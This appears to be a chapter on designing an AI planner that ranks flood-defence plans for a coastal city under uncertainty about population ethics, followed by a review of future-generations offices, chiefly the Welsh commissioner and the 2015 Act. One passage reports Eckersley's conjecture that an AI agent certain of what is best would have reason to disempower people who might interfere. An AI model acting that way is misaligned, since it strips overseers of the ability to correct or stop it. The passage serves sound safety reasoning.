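An AI planner that scores population also needs limits on how it may change population. *Climate change and population* describes how Garrett Hardin and Paul Ehrlich used apocalyptic and unrealistic projections to argue for drastic population control. It also describes newer work by Pachauri that treats the carbon footprint of having a child like that of any other choice, but stresses free choice and human rights. Estimates of that footprint vary across studies, which is another reason not to let a planner raise its score by pushing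 people to have more or fewer children.

The planner must also choose how to handle uncertainty. As Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Population ethics under risk*, most public decisions could lead to any of several populations, yet philosophers have mostly ranked populations as if their sizes were known. Suppose a plan has an equal chance of leading to 1 million people at level 9 or 9 million at level 4. A planner on the average view could average the two levels and score the plan at 6.5. Or it could divide the expected total of 22.5 million by the expected population of 5 million and score the plan at 4.5. By the first calculation, the uncertain plan is better than one that is certain to give everyone a life at level 5, but by the second it is worse.

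## How can a planner act when no theory of population is settled?

The coastal city has to choose a plan before philosophers agree on a theory of population. If the council keeps putting off the choice, it will in effect have chosen Patch. A planner can deal with the disagreement by weighing the theories against each other, leaving some plans unranked, ruling out plans that fall below a minimum standard, or postponing the parts of the decision that can safely wait.

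### Weighing theories by credence

*Credence* is how likely someone thinks a theory is to be true. Suppose the council gives the average view a credence of 40%, and the total view and a critical-level view with a level of 2 a credence of 30% each. The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. The planner would then follow the average view and choose Patch. Both of the other views rank Patch last, so the council would be 60% confident that the planner had picked the worst plan.

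Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that this rule also depends on how people count theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions of it, has only 9% in each. If the remaining 10% is in egoism, they must follow egoism under this rule.

A better rule multiplies a plan's score on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. The scores need a common scale first, because Defend gets 12 million on the total view and 6 on the average view. One way is to rescale each theory's scores so that the worst available plan gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the total view, the scores run from 9.5 million for Patch to 13 million for Relocate, so Defend gets (12 − 9.5) / (13 − 9.5) = 0.71. The last column assumes equal credence in the three views.

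| Plan | Total | Average | Critical-level | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Relocate | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Defend is the best plan on only one view, but it is close to the best on the other two. It ranks first as long as credence in the total view is below 70% and credence in the average view is below 81%, so the council would not need to agree on exact credences.

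### Why large populations take over

Without rescaling, the result can be very different. Suppose the council is 99% confident in the average view and gives the total view 1%. Defend beats Relocate by 1.67 on the average view, while Relocate beats Defend by 1 million on the total view. Weighted by credence, Defend's advantage is about 1.65 and Relocate's is 10,000, so the planner chooses Relocate even though the council is 99% sure it is the worst plan.

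Even if the council sets an exchange rate between average and total welfare, the ranking can still depend on the size of the city. If one point of average welfare matters as much as 2 million points of total welfare, and the council gives the two views equal credence, Defend comes first, with 24 million against 21.7 million for Relocate. But if the city were ten times larger, with the same welfare levels, Relocate would win by 138.7 million to 132 million. This is because the differences on the total view grow with the city, while those on the average view stay the same.

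In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider adding a person, risking human extinction and settling other planets. They show that in each case, if enough people are at stake, the total view or a critical-level view outweighs the other leading theories, however little credence that view has. The result holds for any exchange rate between theories that does not change with the size of the population.

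The numbers need not be extreme. In one of their examples, humanity is expected to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century. Present people could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice produces a net gain on the total view that is 99 times as large as the net loss on a person-affecting view. Someone with a little over 1% credence in the total view, and the rest in the person-affecting view, should make the sacrifice.

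Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the method. If a stranger promises you an unlimited reward for your wallet, you shouldn't hand it over just because there is a tiny chance he is telling the truth. Greaves and Ord think their extinction example is more like insuring a house, because the total view is a serious theory that deserves at least about 1% credence. That comparison seems right for extinction, but less so for a city. The method would require a council with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view to prefer 100 million later residents at a level of 0.2 to Defend.

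A critical level can prevent this. Spreading credence over several critical levels has the same effect as putting it all in their weighted average, so 40% in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10 is equivalent to 50% in a critical level of 2. Lives at 0.2 then count heavily against a plan. But the method can still be very sensitive to small changes in credence. With equal credence in critical levels of 0 and 2, the average level is 1, and Defend and Relocate tie at 10 million. Moving one percentage point of credence from one view to the other would then decide whether the city moves.

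### Objections to rescaling

Rescaling prevents large populations from dominating the decision, but it makes the choice depend on which plans are on the list. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth plan, under which 1 million present residents live at level 5 and 100 million later residents live at 0.05. Nobody wants it, but adding it makes Relocate beat Defend by 0.891 to 0.887. The new plan is so bad on the average and critical-level views that it stretches their scales, which shrinks the gaps between the original plans on those views. On the total view, the new plan falls within the existing range, so Relocate's lead over Defend stays the same size.

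Rescaling also ignores how much the plans differ under each theory. If the three plans differed by only a hundredth of a point on the average view, the best would still get 1 and the worst 0. Supporters see this as giving each theory equal influence, but people who care little about a decision often let others have their way, and a theory that barely separates the plans could likewise count for less.

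*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, rather than just the same distance between best and worst. Defend also comes first if the planner applies this method to the original three plans. However, the scores still depend on which plans are listed, unless somebody can define the set of all possible plans.

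### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to our credence in it. He called this a metaphor that was not "literally and exactly correct". Newberry and Ord later developed a more definite version, in which the delegates make deals, propose new options and then vote. They believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume that they don't.

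In the three-plan example, suppose each view has a third of the delegates. If they make no deal, each group votes for its favourite and each plan has a one-third chance. On the rescaled scores, that lottery is worth 0.57 to the total group, 0.61 to the average group and 0.44 to the critical-level group. Defend is worth 0.71, 0.83 and 1 to them respectively, so all three groups gain by agreeing on it. This approach has an advantage over adding up scores because the planner never has to compare a gain on one theory with a gain on another.

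Suppose one third of the parliament's delegates rank three plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a planner that put the plans to the vote two at a time could keep switching between them. Delegates could avoid some bad sequences by settling many decisions at once, but Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the bargaining would soon become too complex to follow. Eckersley also objects that the parliament's final ranking must still violate at least one of the conditions in the impossibility theorems.

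### Leaving some plans unranked

Eckersley thinks AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. Any complete ranking violates at least one condition that many people find compelling. Philosophers and voters disagree about which condition to give up, so he considers it irresponsible for a designer to make that choice in code. Learning the objective from human judgements does not help, because people's answers to a series of comparisons conflict in the same way.

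He also suspects that certainty makes powerful systems more dangerous. An agent that is sure what is best has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an unsure one has more reason to tolerate them. This is a conjecture, and an uncertain planner could still do great harm. The argument from disagreement is stronger, especially for a public body that must justify its decisions to people on all sides.

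Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons must stay uncertain in any cycle of the kind Arrhenius's theorem produces. In such a cycle, world B is at least as good as world A, C is at least as good as B, D is better than C, and A is at least as good as D. If a planner leaves only the comparison between A and D open, the other three still imply that D is better than A, so the planner has ranked that pair after all. The same happens whichever single comparison it leaves open.

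He proves a similar result for planners that give each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking breaks at least one link in the cycle, so the chances of breaking each link add up to at least 100%. In a cycle of n links, at least one link therefore has a 1/n or greater chance of being broken, which is 25% or more for four links.

A natural way for the planner to leave comparisons open is to use a range of critical levels and rank one plan above another only if the first scores higher at every level in the range. Eckersley gives Broome's theory of a vague neutral level as an example of this kind of uncertain ranking. At a critical level of a, the scores in millions are 12 − 2a for Defend, 13 − 3a for Relocate and 9.5 − 1.5a for Patch.

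| Critical level | Defend | Relocate | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If every level from 0 to 3 is admissible, Defend always beats Patch. Relocate beats Defend at levels below 1 and loses at levels above 1, so the planner leaves that pair unranked. In the four-world example from Arrhenius's theorem, the same range would leave exactly two pairs unranked, A and B and also A and D, which is the minimum number Eckersley's proof allows.

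The planner also leaves Relocate and Patch unranked, because their ranking reverses at a level of about 2.3. If it treats "unranked" as permission to choose either plan, it could switch from Defend to Relocate one year and from Relocate to Patch the next, ending up with a plan that is worse than Defend at every admissible level. To avoid this, it should keep a record of the plans it has given up and never accept a plan that is clearly worse than one of them that is still available.

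Someone also has to choose the range, and a wider range is easier to justify but rules out fewer plans. If it ran from 1.5 to 3, Defend would beat both other plans. If it ran from 0 to 6, the planner could not even rank Defend above Patch.

### Setting a floor

A planner could also set a welfare floor and reject every plan that leaves anyone below it. A floor of 5 rules out Relocate but not Defend or Patch, though Patch only just passes. The city could then choose between the other two by another method, such as the range of critical levels, which favours Defend.

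The council or a national parliament would have to set the floor, probably in terms of needs and capabilities such as safe water and a way out of a flood. People who disagree about whether a larger population is better can still agree that nobody should live behind a failing wall. But present residents would be setting a standard for people who cannot take part in the debate, and they might set it low to save money. They could also set it too high. A floor of 6.5 would rule out all three plans, so the planner needs instructions for what to do when no plan meets the floor.

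Floors are harder to apply when the results are uncertain. Requiring certainty would rule out every plan, since any wall can fail. Averaging over the possible results is too lenient. A plan with an equal chance of leaving everyone at level 2 or level 8 averages 5, yet half the time it leaves everyone far below the floor. A more reasonable rule would require, say, a 95% chance of staying above the floor for the whole century. Even this is demanding, because a wall with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 years. To meet the 95% rule, the yearly risk has to be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

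The main objection is that a floor doesn't account for the number of people. A plan that leaves ten people at 4.9 fails, and so does a plan that leaves a million people in misery. Among the plans that pass, the floor gives no reason to prefer a thriving city of 2 million to a village. If the council allowed up to 2% of residents to fall below the floor, a city of 2 million with 40,000 people below it would pass, while a city of 500,000 with 15,000 below it (3%) would fail. Limiting the number of people below the floor would instead penalise large cities. The council still has to decide how much numbers matter, although a floor makes that decision less urgent by removing the worst plans.

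### Keeping options open

The city could build a low sea wall now and decide later whether to raise it, instead of treating each plan as a single decision as it has so far. Suppose a high wall costs $10 billion. A low wall costs $5 billion, but if the sea rises quickly, the city will have to replace it with a high one for another $10 billion. If the city spends an extra $1 billion on stronger foundations for the low wall, raising it later will cost only $6 billion.

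If there is a 40% chance that the sea will rise quickly, the low wall has an expected cost of 5 + 0.4 × 10 = $9 billion. Stronger foundations lower this to 6 + 0.4 × 6 = $8.4 billion. They are worth paying for even though the city will probably never need them, because they let it wait for better information. Economists call this benefit *option value*. But if waiting brings a 10% chance of a flood that does $20 billion of damage before the city can raise the wall, the expected cost rises to $10.4 billion, and the city should build the high wall at once.

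London has used this approach on a large scale. *Adaptive pathways* are sequences of actions with points at which planners can switch from one sequence to another. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, set out several for the Thames in 2012, with a framework for switching between them as climate projections change, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Planners had narrowed the choice to four options by ruling out those that were ineffective, too expensive or too harmful to wildlife or shipping, according to Climate London (2021). Under the schedule in the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check the sea level, the population and the condition of the defences every five years, and update the plan every ten.

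The original plan favoured either upgrading the Thames Barrier, the row of movable steel gates that protects London from tidal surges, or building a new barrier at Long Reach. In the first full update, in 2023, a new analysis found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer than before, so the Environment Agency kept them all open, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes. The agency also brought forward the deadline for choosing from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. If London had committed to one option in 2012, it would have relied on estimates that were revised about ten years later.

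The plan keeps options open mainly through modest steps. Until 2035, the Environment Agency aims to safeguard land for later defences, according to its *Thames Estuary Asset Management TEAM 2100 programme*. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary* adds that developers can adapt riverside defences so that they can be raised later.

The Thames also shows the danger of waiting. In August 2026, officials told the Financial Times that the barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that the Environment Agency has been using the gates more often than it expected. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and the Thames Barrier* notes that frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, which can make the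 barrier less reliable.

The plan allowed 30 years between choosing a replacement barrier in 2040 and operating it by 2070. If engineers need that long, London should choose the new barrier in the 2020s to have it in the 2050s. The city may be able to work faster, but a plan that relies on waiting needs deadlines early enough to allow for bad news.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed *robust decision making*, which can help planners find such weaknesses. Analysts run each plan through thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in the most likely one. A planner can treat disagreements about value in the same way. Across critical levels from 0 to 3, Defend is never more than 1 million points below the best plan, while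 Relocate can be 2 million below and Patch 3.5 million below. Defend is therefore the most robust of the three, although it does not beat Relocate at every level.

For the coastal city, a staged plan might mean building a low wall on strong foundations and reserving the higher ground. In 2056, the council could decide whether to raise the wall or start moving people. By then it will know much more about the sea, but that knowledge won't show which critical level is right, so delay helps with the moral question only if people use the time to discuss it.

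Waiting is also a choice about population. If the council reserves land for thirty years for a future embankment or city, nobody can build homes there in the meantime, so the city will be smaller than it could have been, and some people who would have been born there will not be.

### Giving the choice back

The procedures below give different answers, but they mostly point the same way.

| Procedure | Result |
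|---|---|
| Rescaled scores, equal credence | Defend |
| Moral parliament, equal credence | Defend, if the delegates make a deal |
| Critical levels from 0 to 3 | Patch is out; Defend and Relocate are unranked |
| Welfare floor of 5 | Relocate is out; Defend and Patch remain |
| Staged plan | Low wall now, with the higher ground in reserve |

Only Defend passes both the critical-level test and the floor. But this agreement depends heavily on the invented numbers, which make Defend a natural compromise. If later residents under Relocate lived at level 5 instead of 4, Relocate would pass the floor. It would also score at least as high as Defend at every critical level from 0 to 3 and have the highest rescaled score, at 0.67 against 0.60. Nobody can forecast welfare a century ahead to within one point. The scores also give both generations equal weight, and a discount factor could change them.

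Eckersley's suggestions for a planner that cannot rank two plans include doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and asking people. Doing nothing would let the old defences decay, and a random choice would be hard to justify to anyone who loses a home. The planner should search first, since a staged plan may be better than either original. If it still cannot rank the plans, it should ask people. A planner that works with probabilities could use Eckersley's rule of acting alone only when one option is ahead of the next by a set margin.

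When the planner asks the council to decide, showing what the choice depends on would be more useful than giving a single score, which would hide the disagreement, or a list of theories, which would mean little to most councillors. For Defend and Relocate, the planner could describe a life at level 1 in ordinary terms, including the person's health, home, work and friendships, and ask whether adding someone with that life would make the city's future better. Councillors who say yes have a reason to prefer Relocate, and those who say no have a reason to prefer Defend. The planner should also show how far each welfare forecast could be wrong before the answer changes, when the council has to decide, and what will happen to the sea wall if it doesn't.

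## What have official representatives of future generations achieved?

Several parliaments and governments have created future-generations offices, which are public bodies charged with speaking for people who are not yet born.

| Body | Years | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993– | Replying to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
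| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Asking for time to examine bills | Parliament appointed no second commissioner |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | 2008–2011 | Investigating complaints and going to court | Became a deputy's job in a larger office |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 2016– | Investigating public bodies and recommending changes | Still active |
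| European commissioner for intergenerational fairness | 2024– | Proposing policy with the other commissioners | Too new to judge |

Israel and Hungary gave their commissioners the strongest powers, and neither office lasted more than about five years in its original form. Finland's committee, which can only study and advise, has lasted more than thirty years.

### Israel and Hungary

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. The law let him take up listed subjects, including the environment, education, health, the economy and demography, but not defence or foreign policy. He could ask government bodies for information, give his opinion on bills and request a reasonable time to prepare it. He had no veto, but a government facing a budget deadline had good reason to negotiate with him because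 he could ask for more time.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), reports that the academics Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop cited Israel as a warning against giving commissioners too much power. According to them, the post ended because the commissioner could delay legislation. That is plausible, since the Knesset was funding an office that could hold up its members' own bills. But some members also objected to the cost, and one case is not enough to tell which objection mattered more.

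In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. He had about 35 staff and could demand documents, call on a polluter to stop and take a case to court. In one case, he investigated a company's plan to build a straw-burning power station at Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. Fülöp opposed the power station and the company never built it, although local residents were fighting it too.

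Only living people can complain to an ombudsman, so the office is better suited to dealing with smoke from a power station than with a slow loss of soil, unless it looks for problems itself.

In 2012, a new constitution merged Hungary's specialised ombudsmen into one office. A deputy in that office now represents future generations and can propose investigations, but depends on the head of the office for most formal action. The deputy still has some influence. In 2018, after the deputy criticised a plan to let people dig wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit, the Constitutional Court blocked it. Because the merger also affected other ombudsmen, it is weak evidence of a reaction against Fülöp's powers. But it does show how easily a new majority can demote an office that represents people who cannot vote.

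### Finland, the United Nations and the European Union

Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on long-term questions and the committee writes a reply. The committee also chooses other subjects to study, often new technologies, but it seldom handles bills and cannot block anything. However, its members vote on every law and some later become ministers, so what they learn may affect decisions that an outside adviser would never hear about, though this influence is very hard to trace.

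Before the Senedd election in May, Derek Walker, the Welsh commissioner, asked the parties to set up a similar committee (Business News Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for ‘Committee for the Future’*, 2026).

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration is not legally binding. It took note of the secretary-general's proposal for a special envoy for future generations but did not create the post. Member states agreed to review progress in 2028.

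The declaration could still matter to national offices. Marie Brousseau-Navarro, Walker's deputy, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2025) that commissioners who defend a group's rights usually start from a declaration of those rights. Wales has none for future generations. She thinks the UN text might one day fill that role, though someone would have to do the legal research first.

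In December 2024, Glenn Micallef of Malta became the European Union's first commissioner with intergenerational fairness in his title, alongside youth, culture and sport. His instructions included preparing a strategy for it, and in 2025 the European Commission asked a panel of 150 citizens for recommendations. Micallef takes part in the Commission's decisions like any other member, but he has no special right to delay them on behalf of future people. Intergenerational fairness also covers disputes between living people, such as young renters and retired homeowners. Those disputes could easily take up most of his time, because people on both sides can lobby him, unlike future people.

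### What the Welsh law requires

Wales has gone further than the others in making future people part of everyday administration. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to follow the Brundtland formula of meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act now covers 56 bodies, eight of them added in 2024. They include the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards, fire authorities, national parks and the National Library, according to Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*.

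The Act's seven goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each body must set its own objectives that contribute as much as possible to all seven, and take reasonable steps to meet them. It must also follow five *ways of working*, which the examples in the table apply to the invented coastal city.

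| Way of working | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Balance short-term needs against long-term ones | Compare costs in 2100 as well as in this year's budget |
| Prevention | Stop problems from starting or getting worse | Strengthen the sea wall before it fails |
| Integration | Consider effects on the other goals and on other bodies' objectives | Check whether the wall would cut a village off from its clinic |
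| Collaboration | Work with others who could help | Plan the wall with the water company |
| Involvement | Involve people who reflect the area's diversity | Ask tenants as well as homeowners |

Prevention counts against Patch, which repairs the damage after each flood. The five ways of working govern how a public body reaches a decision, so a council could follow all of them and still choose either Defend or Relocate.

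### Advice and reviews

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales usually works by giving advice. In the *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026), the commissioner, Walker, advised a minister on energy after holding a round table with interested groups and hiring a think tank, the Institute of Welsh Affairs, to help. The government wanted renewable sources to match all of Wales's electricity consumption by 2035. The letter cites an estimate that this would require four times the present capacity.

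If advice is not enough, the commissioner can use section 20 of the Act to review whether a public body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. Walker called this the strongest power he has, though not a strong one. Public bodies must take part, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but they don't have to carry them out.

His predecessor, Sophie Howe, carried out the first two section 20 reviews. The first, in 2020, examined how nine public bodies spent £6.3 billion a year on building projects, goods and services. According to Wales247, she found that they often did not spend this money in the interests of future generations, and that the Welsh Government was failing to show clear leadership on spending. The second, begun in January 2022, examined how the government itself was applying the Act. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales'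 *Section 20 Review 2022*, her staff held more than 40 sessions with ministers, civil servants and others.

Walker says the bodies accepted the recommendations of both reviews and worked with the office to deliver them. The Institute of Welsh Affairs told the committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change. Both could be right, since a body can accept and discuss a recommendation without changing much about what it buys. Howe added that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. Counting reviews misses these cases and so understates the power's effect, but outsiders have little evidence of them beyond the commissioner's word.

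### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Welsh law often cite the M4 relief road south of Newport, which the Welsh Government planned for years but never built. It would have run for about 14 miles across the Gwent Levels, a wetland with protected wildlife, at an estimated cost of well over £1 billion. Howe objected during the public inquiry into the scheme. The government's lawyers had argued that the Act allowed ministers to balance economic gains against environmental harm, and she thought this reading would set a dangerous precedent for other public bodies.

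The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building the road. In June 2019, the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it. He said that Wales could not afford the road and that, even if it could, he would have given the environmental damage more weight than the inspector did.

It is unclear whether the commissioner's public opposition to the motorway led the government to drop it. Drakeford gave two reasons that did not depend on her, and said each was enough by itself. Conservation groups had also campaigned against the road for years. Drakeford had been first minister for only six months, so the change of leader may explain the decision better than a change of mind.

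The public record shows at most that Howe gave the opponents a legal argument and made it easier for a first minister to overrule an inspector. To show more, researchers would need evidence from inside the government that her advice changed someone's view. Howe was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee how hard it is to prove that a decision resulted from the Act.

### Ten years on

The committee took evidence from May to December 2025 and published *Fit for the Future?* in March 2026. It found good practice in places but little change across the system. Its chair, Jenny Rathbone, said in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) that "implementation has been too slow."

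The committee also spoke to nearly 350 members of the public. Few had heard of the Act, though they generally liked its aims once somebody explained them. Many felt that public bodies did not listen. One said the council listened when residents chose benches for a park, but never on anything important. Awareness is much higher among professionals. In a survey for the commissioner's office, nearly 80% of its contacts said they understood the Act at least fairly well.

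Some witnesses thought public bodies had learned the Act's vocabulary without changing what they did. The Institute of Welsh Affairs called this "future-generations washing". Climate Cymru, a campaign network, complained of box-ticking.

Money seems to explain much of the gap. A health board that overspends is in trouble this year, while preventing diabetes brings benefits over decades and may save money for somebody else. Walker asked the government to set aside a protected and growing budget for prevention. It refused, saying that this would give public bodies less freedom to manage their own money, and that prevention is hard to separate out because it should influence every decision. The committee did not accept the second argument. The committee has a point, because nobody can tell when a council has cut prevention if it is part of everything the council does.

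The commissioner's budget is another problem. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or about 5 pence for every £1,000. Walker has lost five staff. His predecessor could save money one year to pay for a section 20 review the next, but Walker can no longer hold reserves because the accounting rules changed. His funding also comes from the Welsh Government, one of the bodies he has to review.

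The committee called this unacceptable. It wanted an immediate solution to the problem with reserves, and suggested that the Senedd, rather than ministers, should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner. It also recommended that the next government strengthen accountability under the Act and consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals.

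### Persuasion or enforcement

Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, told the committee that the lack of enforceable rights was deliberate. She saw no need for stronger enforcement, but she was open to changing how the government funds reviews. She also thought a full evaluation could consider the committee's other ideas. Walker had earlier asked for a review of the Act, which the Welsh Government (2026) said it was "considering positively for the future". The election in May then brought in a new government, which Walker has urged to choose long-term action over quick fixes (Gregory, 2026, *New Welsh Government urged to focus on long-term action over quick wins*).

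Howe, Jane Davidson (a former minister who helped to create the Act) and the Auditor General for Wales all favour persuasion, partly because the work is difficult. Brousseau-Navarro compared it to swimming, which most people learn with somebody beside them rather than from a manual. A council that expects its adviser to sue may stop asking for advice, or may hire lawyers to show that it followed the procedure. The Israeli precedent may also support their case.

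Walker's wage campaign gives some idea of how fast persuasion works. In April 2025, he asked every public body to get accredited for paying the real living wage, a voluntary rate based on living costs. By November, four more had done so, bringing the total to 17 out of 56. At that rate, the other 39 would take between five and six years, assuming that the easiest cases did not come first and that the four acted because he asked.

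Critics reply that ten years was long enough for coaching. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, said advice was important while bodies were getting used to their duties, but that the approach must now change. Nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a decision. According to Food Sense Wales, campaigners tried to use it against fast-food outlets and failed.

Brousseau-Navarro described three types of commissioner in Wales. A *promoter*, such as the Future Generations Commissioner, advises and encourages. A *champion*, such as the Children's Commissioner, defends a group's rights and can help individuals with their cases. A *regulator*, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, checks whether public bodies meet legal standards and can impose consequences if they don't. The committee did not want to turn the Future Generations Commissioner into a regulator. It regarded giving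 the commissioner the power to start legal challenges as a more gradual change.

That power might achieve less than its supporters hope. A judge can easily check whether a council consulted anyone, but will struggle to decide whether a bypass is contrary to "a resilient Wales". Walker says people who have gone to court under the Act have had little success because it contains no specific standards. For legal challenges to work, Wales probably has to write some standards first, such as a minimum period over which a council must assess flood risk. Howe's narrower proposal would avoid part of this difficulty by letting the commissioner go to court only when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review.

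### Energy and data centres in 2026

In July 2026, Walker announced the third section 20 review, on energy. Marine Energy Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales announces review into energy policy and decision-making* describes the review's aim as finding out how Wales can move quickly to renewable energy in a way that brings more benefit to local communities. The office collected views from public bodies, businesses and community groups in July and August, and planned to settle the formal scope in October.

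Data centres make the question more urgent. The UK government says an AI growth zone in south Wales, an area it has chosen for new data centres, could use more than 1 gigawatt by the early 2030s. According to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*, that equals 13% of Wales's generating capacity in 2024, and data centres could produce between 0.9% and 3.4% of the UK's greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 to 2035.

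On 21 November, Walker called for a pause in approving AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). CPRW, a countryside charity, soon backed him. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) describes the demand as a pause until there is a full assessment of the centres' combined environmental impact.

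The argument about combined impact is a good one, because a planning committee that considers data centres one at a time may find each acceptable, even though ten would take power that Wales needs for heating and transport. A pause also keeps options open, since it is easier to approve a building next year than to remove one. But developers may take the jobs elsewhere, and the same servers may run on dirtier electricity in another country. A pause without a deadline could also become a ban without a vote.

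Walker, the Welsh commissioner, can only ask ministers and planning authorities to pause approvals, whereas Israel's commissioner had a legal right to request time to examine a bill. If they do pause approvals, it will be a better test of his influence than the M4 case, because he made a specific public request before the decision and researchers could check who else was asking for the same thing.

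### How the offices decide what future people need

None of these offices can ask the people it represents what they want. In Wales, the goals came from parliament-style drafting and a 2014 national conversation called "The Wales We Want", in which residents said what kind of country they hoped to leave behind. Walker would like to repeat the exercise for the year 2100. Such exercises collect living people's wishes for the future, so they have all the weaknesses of using those wishes as a proxy for what future people will want.

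Wales measures progress towards the goals with 50 national indicators and 17 milestones, and the government reports on them every year. The government must also publish a report on future trends after each Senedd election. However, public bodies do not have to use the indicators to monitor their own work. Between them, these bodies have set nearly 300 objectives and about 2,200 steps towards meeting them, and Walker says the lack of a common framework makes it impossible to assess progress towards those objectives.

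The commissioner must also choose which problems to take up. Walker has said he chose energy partly because individuals, communities and public bodies keep telling him that it matters. Listening to them is a sensible way to find out where public policy is failing people, but it favours problems that someone alive has noticed and helps little with a danger that will first hurt people in 2090.

Living children often stand in for the unborn. In its report, the committee thanked the children in its focus groups for representing "the views and frustrations of future generations". A ten-year-old in Swansea will live with today's decisions for longer than the minister who makes them, but unlike the unborn, she can complain now and vote in a few years. She may also want different things from someone born in 2100. She is still a real person, whereas the commissioner's annual report uses a fictional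 girl from 2050 called Ameerah.

The Welsh mandate also covers people alive today. This makes it easier to defend politically, because a minister can support it without asking voters to give anything up. It also means the office can do useful work that does little for the distant future. The living-wage campaign, for example, mainly helps people who already have jobs.

Population size hardly features in the Welsh goals. A healthier or more equal Wales could have 2 million people or 5 million, and most of the indicators are rates or percentages, which work like averages. One exception is the milestone of a million Welsh speakers by 2050. Wales could reach it by teaching more people Welsh or by having more people, and both would count equally. Israel's law included demography in its commissioner's list of subjects, but this gave the commissioner no guidance on whether a larger population would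 be better.

The offices can avoid the non-identity problem because of their mandates' wording. The Welsh Act refers to "future generations" as a group and protects their ability to meet their needs, whoever they turn out to be. This standard is close to the threshold version of harm and is probably good enough for a public body.

But the Act has the same main gap as the Brundtland formula, since it gives no way to rank Defend and Relocate if later residents could meet their needs under both. A designer who copied the Welsh goals into an AI planner would get a useful list of things to check, but would still have to decide how much the number of people matters.

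### Do they change outcomes?

The Auditor General for Wales, whose staff examine how public bodies apply the Act, published one of the most useful assessments in 2025. He found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and everyday decisions, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. He concluded that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* also reported. His findings describe how officials work and don't measure effects on anyone's health or safety. His examinations mostly cover how bodies set their objectives, and he has asked for wider duties so that he can examine more.

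The national indicators measure results more directly, and they show mixed progress. Walker says Wales is not on track to meet its seven goals. That does not prove the Act has failed, because Wales has been through Brexit, a pandemic and a sharp rise in living costs since 2015, and the indicators might have been worse without the Act. Improvements might also have happened anyway.

The evidence lacks a comparison with places or bodies the Act does not cover. Researchers could compare trends in Wales and similar parts of England before and after 2015, but Wales also runs its own health, education and transport policies, so they could not tell which differences came from the Act. They could get slightly better evidence by checking whether the eight bodies added in 2024 then changed their spending more than the 48 already covered. But eight is a small sample, and the government did not choose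 them at random.

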